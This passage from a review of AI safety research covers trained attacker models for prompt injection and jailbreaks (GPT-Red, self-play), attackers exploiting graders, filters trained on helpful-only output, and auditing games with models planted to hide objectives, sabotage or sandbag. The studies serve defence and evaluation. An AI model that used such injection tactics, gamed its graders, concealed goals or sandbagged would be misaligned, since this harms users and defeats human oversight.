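The proof relies on the defender being able to refuse every request safely, but the actual training penalises refusing harmless requests. The argument still works if some allowed defender answers every request safely, but that is an extra assumption. The proof also treats the answer to each request as fixed, but a language model normally samples its words. A defender that usually answered a request well but occasionally answered it unsafely could keep a high enough average score to remain at equilibrium. The theorem is therefore a reason to try self-play, but experiments are needed to show that it works.

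Those experiments covered five models. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to disguised harmful requests from two collections, and how often they answered harmless requests that looked like attacks. Each cell gives the figures before and after training.

| Model | WildGuardTest attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37% → 25% | 87% → 54% | 99% → 97% |
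| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% → 18% | 86% → 49% | 99% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17% → 8% | 74% → 37% | 99% → 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% → 9% | 68% → 21% | 98% → 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, stripped | 48% → 14% | 99% → 24% | 99% → 81% |

These are large improvements with little over-refusal, except in the stripped model. The paper's headline claim of reductions of up to 95% appears to describe undisguised requests, on which the ordinary Llama went from 6.3% to 0.3%. Attacks over several turns remained a serious problem. One such method succeeded against the trained Qwen2.5-14B on 66% of goals, down from 76%.

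Training Qwen2.5-14B only as a defender, on a fixed set of requests, reduced the rate of harmful answers to the WildJailbreak attacks from 74% to 51%. Self-play reduced it to 37%, so nearly two-thirds of the improvement would have come without self-play.

Self-play had a clearer benefit for the variety of attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

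Using one model for both roles saves memory, but the finished defender has also been trained to write attacks. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which also uses one model, describes that model's weights as pulled towards both rewards at once. Using separate models avoids this and lets the developer choose a stronger attacker. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B became more robust when trained against an attacker with 14 billion weights than against one with 7 billion. Both versions resisted attacks far better than the version trained with Self-RedTeam. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders at once, which made its attacks more varied than training against a single defender.

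### When a successful attack is not a success

An attacker learns to do whatever earns a reward, so it can learn to exploit any mistake the judge makes. Beutel and colleagues call this an open problem. An attacker that is exploiting the judge can look just like one that has found a weakness in the defender.

Liu, Kemik and colleagues found two ways for this to happen at the bank. The first occurs when the attack is invalid. In one task, the attacker had to hide a piece of personal information from a detector. If it left the information out or changed a digit, the detector found nothing because the correct information wasn't there. The training system therefore gives no reward unless the exact information is present. That check can be too strict, because a disguised version may still be readable. The best alternative they tested wrongly accepted 2.5% of attacks that lacked the information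 and wrongly rejected 3% of those that contained it.

The second fault is that the judge may credit an attack that didn't achieve its goal. A reply may break a different rule from the one under test, or it may be a proper refusal that the judge misreads. The researchers searched for suspicious cases among the successes credited by their judge, Claude Opus 4.8. One researcher reviewed 274 of them by hand and found that the attack had missed its goal in every case. Because these cases were picked for looking suspicious, they don't show how common such errors are, but they show that a strong judge can make them repeatedly.

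A second, specialised judge rejected 223 of the 274. In a broader sample, it also rejected a third of the cases that Opus had counted as successes. Some of those rejections may be further corrections, and others may be real successes that the second judge missed. The researchers have not yet tested whether replacing the judge during training would produce a better attacker.

How the reward is built seems to affect how often attackers exploit it. Padmakumar and colleagues saw little exploitation when they trained an attacker on many goals, each with its own marking scheme. An attacker they trained on one goal, with a simple automatic detector as the judge, wrote less complex attacks and exploited the detector more often.

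A model also has to encounter a fault often enough to learn to exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied this in models solving maths problems, with a judge built to accept any answer that lacked the required formatting. One model began to exploit the fault after the judge accepted about 300 such answers. Another produced only five in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit it. Attackers may be more likely to find such faults than models doing maths, because novelty bonuses and self-play push them to keep trying unusual inputs.

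## How much safety have trained attackers bought?

GPT-Red is the best-documented case, because OpenAI has published both how it trained the attacker and how the GPT-5.6 models performed after learning from its attacks. Those models are Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's own tests show very large gains. But in one outside test there was almost no difference between Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and in another a small attacker beat Luna in nearly every scenario.

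### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI's earlier *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find attacks on the agent in its web browser. Early versions of GPT-Red supplied training attacks for production models from about GPT-5.2 onwards. GPT-Red itself started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a new GPT-5 model. OpenAI says this makes it the largest documented safety training run.

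GPT-Red learned through self-play. Each round begins with an ordinary job for a defender model, such as researching a question on the web or fixing some code. When the defender is about to read outside material, the software pauses the job and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender leak private data or delete a directory. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. It then submits one final version, which the software inserts into the material. The defender continues the job, and the software scores both models. The defender earns its reward only if it finishes the original job and resists the attack.

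The practice attempts help a great deal. In a separate experiment, OpenAI prompted a helpful-only model to attack a GPT-5 model. The attacking model did better when it revised an attack over a series of tries than when it made the same number of independent tries, and the advantage grew with the number of tries.

An attacker that could edit anything would win easily and teach the defender little. A criminal can plant text on a web page but usually can't rewrite the search tool that fetches it. OpenAI therefore lets GPT-Red change only one tool result (whatever a website or program sends back to the defender) or a few unimportant files. GPT-Red can't change privileged files, such as a user's standing instructions to a coding agent. Some tasks also restrict the attack's length or format. If GPT-Red replaces a picture, the new one must keep the facts the defender needs for its job.

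In other ways, GPT-Red has an easier task than a criminal would. It usually receives the user's latest request, and after a practice attempt it sometimes receives a record of everything the defender did, often including the probability the defender assigned to each token.

Programs and judge models check every submission, and an attack that breaks the limits gets no reward. In jailbreak training, the checks also reject requests that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for, say, a translation. OpenAI reports that these checks work very well, but bases this on reading examples and gives no error rate. Its attackers learned to exploit some flaws in the scoring. One asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted that reply as breaking a ban on emojis and symbols. OpenAI later improved the grading for its tests of GPT-5.6 to remove such ambiguities.

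GPT-Red's attacks stayed varied because its defenders had different weaknesses. A trick that beat one defender might fail against the next, so the attacker did better by probing whichever model it faced and adapting. To check this, OpenAI trained an early attacker against nine fixed defenders, then took the attacks that had beaten each defender and tried them on the other eight. Many of the attacks were specific to their original target.

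Self-play also kept the attacker from forgetting how to beat earlier defenders. In a smaller run, later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender. When OpenAI trained the attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker became good at beating that defender but did worse against others.

### How strong the attacker became

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a private replica of a public prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Gray Swan, an AI security company, describes what appears to be the original contest, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user, and 8,648 attempts met that standard.

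Some of GPT-Red's lead over people comes from its access to the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5, prompted to write a single attack without practising, did about as well as the human testers. GPT-5.5 did much better when it could practise on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. Training mattered most on hard problems. In the ten data-theft scenarios OpenAI used to compare the two models, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones but stopped making progress on the harder ones. OpenAI cautions that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never try.

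Another test used a live AI agent from the company Andon Labs, which runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent chats with customers, sets prices and orders stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on, and three goals. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. In the attack the paper describes, GPT-Red impersonated a trusted administrator. The test shows that an attack developed in a simulation can work on the real system, though one vending machine isn't enough to estimate how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere.

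### What GPT-5.6 gained

After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used it to write prompt injections and mixed them into the training of GPT-5.6. The results below use different measures, so they should not be combined.

| Test | Where the attacks came from | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | GPT-Red | 0.05% of attacks succeeded (Sol) |
| Replica contest | GPT-Red, writing new attacks | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
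| Imitated reasoning | An earlier attacker that specialised in it | 95.9% of attacks failed, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Held-out sets | Attacks, tasks and a whole field kept out of training | Between just over 50% and 89% of attacks failed |
| Contest entries | Human contestants | All attacks failed |
| Search and function calls | OpenAI's collection of known attacks | 91% of attacks failed (Sol), up from 70% for GPT-5.4 |

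The last row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In a direct injection, the user tries to override rules set by the company running the product, for example by getting the model to reveal a secret code. A 0.05% failure rate means the model fails about once in 2,000 attacks.

Indirect injection, where the instructions are hidden in outside material, is the bigger danger for agents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The 84% for GPT-5.1 is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found an attack that worked, so these figures don't show that the success rate fell from 84% to 4%.

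The difference matters because attackers can try again. If every attempt on Sol had an independent 3.77% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0377)^{15} \approx 0.44$$

Real attempts aren't independent. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so successes cluster there and the true figure is usually lower.

The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% is for attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, so that the model mistakes the attacker's instruction for its own conclusion. An early version of GPT-Red and outside researchers found this weakness independently at about the same time. It is the clearest case of a trained attacker finding a serious flaw that its developer then largely fixed. However, the comparison with GPT-5.1 makes the improvement look as large as possible, because that model had no training on attacks from GPT-Red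 or its predecessors.

The held-out sets are a better test of how the model handles unfamiliar attacks. For one set, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. For others, it held out one dataset from each kind of task, and it left agentic coding out of this training entirely. These sets are hard by design, and grading errors mean that no model could score 100% on all of them. Still, nearly half of the attacks succeeded on the set where GPT-5.6 did worst.

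The perfect result on the contest entries is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people wrote those attacks for earlier models and had no chance to revise them against GPT-5.6.

### Whether the model refuses more

GPT-Red's training discouraged over-refusal because defenders earned a reward only if they finished their original task. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 for over-refusal and reports that the model's normal abilities were unaffected. It concludes that the gains came from better resistance to malicious instructions rather than from refusing more legitimate requests. But it published no figures for these tests, so outsiders can't tell how small a change the tests would have detected.

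Users of Sol may still run into more refusals because OpenAI added stricter cybersecurity safeguards at the same time, separate from the GPT-Red training. These safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, and OpenAI acknowledged that they can get in the way of legitimate work.

### Testing a defender with the attacker that trained it

The main weakness of OpenAI's evidence is that the defender trained last. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI then tested GPT-5.6 mostly with attacks from GPT-Red and related attackers. GPT-Red could revise its attacks during the contest test, but it had never trained against GPT-5.6. A harder test would continue training GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6.

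OpenAI also built the attacker, the defender, most of the scenarios and the graders. It has not published results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so other changes between models may account for some of the improvement. The best evidence that the attacks themselves helped comes from an experiment on a smaller GPT-5 model. OpenAI compared training it against a prompted attacker, a prompted attacker allowed to practise, and an attacker trained by self-play. Training against the self-play attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender on held-out direct injections.

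GPT-Red's training was also uneven, with less on images, attacks that unfold over several turns, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. On OpenAI's test of multi-turn jailbreaks, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) likewise reports that the versions released in August were comparable to their predecessors. OpenAI was still revising that test and treats the results as only a rough guide. The results are consistent with this training protecting mainly against the kinds of attack it includes.

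Google DeepMind had tried a smaller version of this approach a year earlier. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Shi, Lin and colleagues used several automated methods to plant instructions in material Gemini would read, revising them until the model sent a user's private information to the attacker. They then fine-tuned Gemini to ignore such instructions and complete the user's task. The fine-tuned model was harder to attack, but attacks adapted to it still sometimes worked. OpenAI groups this with earlier work in which attackers were either prompted or trained on narrow goals. GPT-Red trained on a far wider range of tasks and goals, but Google's main lesson, that a defence which stops a fixed set of attacks may fail once the attacker can adjust to it, applies to both projects.

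That lesson holds well beyond Gemini. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that adaptive attackers could break many published defences that looked strong in their developers' own tests.

### What outside tests found

*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes results that Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, published for several companies' models on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. The table shows how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeded.

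| Model | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 2.0% |

Sol was barely better than GPT-5.5, even though it had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The benchmark leaves plenty of room for improvement, since The Decoder reports that two other Claude models also scored below 3%. Anthropic has a stake in how its models rank against OpenAI's, but much less of one in how two OpenAI models compare.

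A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, close to the 3.77% in OpenAI's own test. But the two tests differ on how much Sol improved. A likely reason is that GPT-Red had trained to beat GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 looks weaker against GPT-Red than against attacks from other sources.

The tests also rank the three GPT-5.6 models differently. Luna was the most resistant to GPT-Red and Sol the least, but the order was reversed on Gray Swan's benchmark. A model's rank against GPT-Red is therefore a poor guide to its rank against a different attacker.

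In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a new attacker against finished GPT-5.6 models, a kind of test missing from OpenAI's results. The attacker has only 4 billion weights. They trained it on one of the three kinds of task in AgentDyn, a public benchmark for agents, and tested it on all three. The table shows how often at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

| Target | Had the attacker trained against it? | Attack succeeds within ten attempts |
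|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes | 45.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 47.3% |

Even a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 2.94% in OpenAI's test. The two figures are not directly comparable because the scenarios differed and Yin and colleagues ran the models at medium reasoning effort. But the gap is very large, and one obvious difference is that this attacker had trained against Luna while GPT-Red had not.

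Attackers trained with two earlier methods never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna or Terra. A developer who had tested only with those attackers would have measured a failure rate of zero on models that a better attacker could often beat.

Training an attacker against a particular target can greatly increase its success rate. Further training against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 raised the share of scenarios in which one attacker succeeded against that model within ten attempts from 35.5% to 82.3%. The same training also raised its success rate against Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to prompt injection, from 22.0% to 73.9%.

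Yin and colleagues tested models in simulated environments, without all the protections a finished product might have. An agent that follows a hidden instruction to transfer money does no damage if its user refuses to approve the payment. TechRepublic similarly notes that OpenAI's figures measure successful attacks in tests, not the chance of a real breach.

### What changed with GPT-6

OpenAI continued the GPT-Red training with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks became about 18 times rarer. Resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%.

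This time an outside benchmark also showed a clear improvement. Using 1,810 attacks from its recent contests, Gray Swan estimated that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against Sol. (Sol's earlier score of 20.0% comes from Anthropic's report, so the two scores for Sol are not directly comparable.) This roughly threefold reduction is far smaller than the one OpenAI measured with GPT-Red but much larger than the gain from GPT-5.5 to Sol. Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards switched on, and OpenAI had also added new training techniques, so GPT-Red may account for only part of the reduction.

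OpenAI also improved its jailbreak tests. Half of the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data for Astra. The attackers in its multi-turn tests were also kept out of training and, according to OpenAI, were quite different from the ones used in it. Astra did better than earlier models on both kinds of test. OpenAI still built these attackers, but resisting them is better evidence of general resistance than resisting the attacker that supplied the training data.

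The smaller GPT-6 models may be less well protected. An attacker that had never trained against any GPT-6 model succeeded against GPT-6 Luna within ten attempts in 47.3% of scenarios. Its success rate was 80% on software tasks from GitHub and 15% on shopping tasks.

No one is known to have trained a new attacker against the finished Astra, as Yin and colleagues did with Luna and Terra. Without such a test, the case for trained attackers is strong for the kinds of attack they have already found but considerably weaker for other kinds.

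## How are harmful models used to test and train other safeguards?

Some attacks still work no matter how well a developer trains a model to resist them, so developers add other safeguards. They filter the model's inputs and outputs, test what it could do without its refusals, and audit it for hidden flaws. The filters and tests rely on models stripped of their refusals, and the audits rely on model organisms with planted flaws.

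### Writing the examples that filters learn from

Training a filter takes thousands of forbidden requests and answers, which an ordinary chat model would refuse to write. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic used a helpful-only model to write them.

The process starts with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks advice on purifying restricted chemicals. The helpful-only model writes requests for every kind of content on the list, with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any examples in which the helpful-only model refused. Software then translates, rephrases and disguises the examples so that the filter trains on the same content in many forms. The helpful-only model also reads descriptions of known jailbreaks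 and writes new ones.

Anthropic trained two filters on this material. The input filter reads the user's request. The output filter estimates, at every token, whether the whole reply will be harmful, so it can stop a reply partway through.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a guarded copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as the helpful-only model's answers did.

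None of the 113 submitted reports met this standard on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the output filter triggered.

The prototype was far too strict to use, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. For a later version, Anthropic built the filters from a smaller model and greatly expanded the list of harmless content. Automated attacks seeking chemical-weapons information succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and less than 5% with them. The filters raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. However, the thousands of hours of human testing were done on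 the prototype, not on this later version. The refusal figure comes from only 5,000 conversations, and the increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix two weaknesses that further testing exposed in this design. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through harmless text. Others had the model disguise its reply so that it looked harmless to a filter that checked the reply without the request. Anthropic responded by building a filter that reads the request and reply together.

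That filter took more computing power to run, so Anthropic put a lighter check in front of it. In the final version, the check is a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity, which the model computes anyway. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter. In the table below, a serious weakness is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Computing use is relative to the earlier design.

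| Design | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Internal check, then a larger filter | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

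The clearest improvement is the reduction in compute. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but their rebuilt version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop in refusals did not come from the new architecture.

The gain in security is less certain than it appears from the table. At the earlier design's rate, testers would be expected to find three or four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours. Experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two filters in sequence, with considerable effort and automated tools.

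It is also unclear how much the helpful-only model contributed. Sharma and colleagues found that larger filters, more training data and more disguises generally helped, but those experiments did not vary which model wrote the examples. The practical case for using a helpful-only model is still strong, because training the filters takes a lot of harmful text and the filters run without that model once training ends.

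### Measuring the worst case before release

Filters protect a model only while its developer runs it. Someone who downloads open weights can run the model without the filters and fine-tune away its refusals, so testing the model as released reveals little about what a hostile user could do with it.

OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made deliberately harmful versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. It trained one version to stop refusing, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking. It assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the altered weights.

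Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to show what attackers could already download. They also used OpenAI's o3 as a reference for danger, because OpenAI had judged it to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3 so that refusals would not hide its ability.

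The biology results show why it matters to test a stripped version. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. However, it was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that task.

On OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it was about equal to o3 on average, and it scored roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but on most tests at least one other open-weight model scored close to the ordinary gpt-oss.

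Training for hacking made little difference. The model improved slightly on professional-level security puzzles, though the gain could be due to chance, and it still scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Most failures came from general problems, such as poor use of time and tools, that extra security training did not fix.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available to the public but would not advance them substantially. It says the findings contributed to its decision to release the models. In the study, Wallace and colleagues did not try to determine the overall level of risk.

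An experiment like this can show that a model is at least this dangerous, but it can't rule out that someone will make it more dangerous. The training sets were small, the tools around the model were basic, and the hacking set contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous biology out of the original training data and did not test the effect of putting it back. An attacker who keeps the weights can try all of this later, with better methods.

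Comparing a model only with its rivals can miss risk that builds up gradually. Each release may add only a little to what is already public, yet a long series of them could lead to a very dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well. Their comparison was cautious in one respect, because they did not fine-tune the rival models to be harmful and so probably underestimated them.

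### The safety gap

Outside researchers can run a version of this test on any open-weight model. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, published software for it, which Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, used on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The software strips a copy of the model and compares it with the original on this measure:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

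Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects that the model gets right. These questions are harmless, so even a cautious model will answer them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the difference between the stripped model's score and the original's.

In biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion weights, to about 85% for the largest, with 405 billion. Removing the models' refusals barely changed their accuracy, but it raised compliance from usually below 5% to as much as 95%. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both models, the smallest model's score would rise from about 0.03 to 0.52 and the largest model's from 0.04 to 0.81. The two models look almost equally safe before their refusals are removed, so a test that leaves refusals in place would not show most of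 the difference between them.

The scores are better for comparing models than for estimating real danger. A model that complied with every request and guessed at random among four choices would score 0.25. Multiplying compliance by accuracy also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on the harmless test questions, which may not be true. Dombrowski and colleagues found that one way of stripping the models made their ordinary answers noticeably worse, while another did not. A developer who tests only one stripped copy may therefore underestimate the risk.

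Neither model family had safeguards designed to survive tampering. More recent work suggests the problem is widespread. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers from the university and FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and could modify every one to bypass its protections.

### Planting a flaw to test the auditors

An alignment audit is a search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. When auditors find nothing, the model may have no such behaviour, or they may have missed it. An auditing game removes this ambiguity. One team plants a flaw in a model and another team looks for it without knowing what it is, so if the second team finds nothing, it has missed the flaw.

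Anthropic ran a game of this kind in 2025 with four human teams. The flaw was a hidden objective to exploit reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents describing about 50 supposed errors in those scores, such as higher scores for answers that recommended films. It then trained the model to exploit most of these errors and to conceal this.

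In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to have the same flaw. The model also exploited errors that it had read about but never practised exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits. It often revealed this objective under questioning before it was trained to conceal it, but almost never afterwards.

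Three of the four teams found the objective. Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the objective in 13% of runs. It often fixed on an early guess. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the training data and inspecting internal activity were both key to success, and an auditor who can only chat with a model can do neither. The percentages may be slightly inflated, because Anthropic had also used this puzzle to develop the agent.

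Auditors have had mixed results since then. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, in which auditors had 160 person-hours to identify which of five models were sandbagging. A sandbagging model performs below its real ability on a test. The auditors classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged the other three models, which the opposing team had given odd but harmless habits as decoys. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, which was still slightly worse than guessing.

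A third game had easier targets. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but not to evade an audit. They mixed these with two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, and a human auditor then classified all five models correctly within two hours.

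The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but the software hid it by averaging thousands of conversations. The auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The benign models were also unusually erratic, and Treutlein and colleagues say the averages would have exposed every saboteur if the benign models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released models.

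A game with a single flaw can't show whether a method works generally, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with 14 different flaws, including flattery, invented citations and a hidden preference for Russia's interests. They planted each flaw by training some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. They also used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, investigated each model and could make ten guesses about its flaw.

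With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the flaw in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied pieces of text for the suspect model to continue, raised the rate to 58%. Tools for inspecting internal activity helped with some models but did worse than the best text-based tools, unlike in the 2025 game.

How researchers planted the flaw mattered as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51% of the time on the easiest group of models, which learned the flaw from documents. It succeeded 22% of the time on the hardest group, which learned from conversations and was trained more strongly not to confess. On that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points. A developer who tested an auditing tool only on the easy models would greatly overestimate how well it works.

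### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

The main objection to model organisms is that a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Researchers usually plant a flaw by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave its own traces in the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 model organisms with that of the models they came from. Even on unrelated text, the differences often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, and an AI agent could use them to work out what the model had learned. Ordinary training covers many subjects and would probably leave weaker, more scattered traces. A tool that performs well on model organisms may therefore be detecting traces of the fine-tuning rather than the planted flaw.

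*RTLReviewBench* (2026) offers a rough comparison from computer-chip design. Twelve AI models looked for two kinds of bug in the same 42 designs. They missed 9 of 504 bugs that researchers had planted by making a small change to correct code, and 28 of 504 that a language model had introduced while writing the code. Both rates are low, and a bug in a chip is very different from a hidden objective. Still, the reviewers missed the language model's bugs about three times as often, so testing them only on planted bugs would have made them look more reliable than they were.

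Planted flaws could also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models did not have to reason about it in writing, where an auditor might notice. A model that developed this behaviour by itself might reveal it in its written reasoning, but it might also adapt to the auditors' methods and be harder to catch.

The same doubt applies to removing sandbagging. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in all of Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models. But the makers of these models had trained them to underperform unless a password was present, so that they could prove the hidden ability was there. Taylor and colleagues warn that such a simple rule may be easier to undo than sandbagging that serves a model's own goals. The same training also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement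 did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Researchers have responded by trying to make planted flaws more natural and more varied. *Narrow Finetuning* recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible without losing the flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) measures how natural the altered model is. In one test, a classifier has to distinguish the altered model's written reasoning from the original's. If the altered model were perfectly natural, the classifier would be right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. AuditBench varies the training method because nobody knows which method produces flaws most like those of future models. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that all of its models are still narrow fine-tunes.

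These measures reduce the problem, but they can't show that a planted flaw is as hard to find as a natural one. A method's failure on model organisms is therefore more informative than its success, at least where the planted flaws are easier to find. There is some evidence that success can carry over to natural flaws. One of Anthropic's auditing agents found seven of ten planted behaviours in test models, and also found unplanted ones in Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into a state that Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". The share of Claude 4's unplanted behaviours that it found is unknown, because no complete list of them exists.

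## Can harm pass from the instrument to the model it should protect?

Anthropic trained its filters on text that a helpful-only model wrote, and several other methods also train one model on the output of a worse one. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that deleting the bad examples before training may not be enough, because a model can pick up a trait from another model's text even when nothing in the text refers to the trait. They called this subliminal learning.

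### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In their best-known experiment, the researchers used a prompt to tell a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls. They then had the teacher continue lists of random numbers and threw out any reply that contained anything but numbers. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, and the student came to prefer owls too. Traits also passed through code and written reasoning, and students of a misaligned teacher became misaligned. But the owl preference did not pass between models with different origins, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

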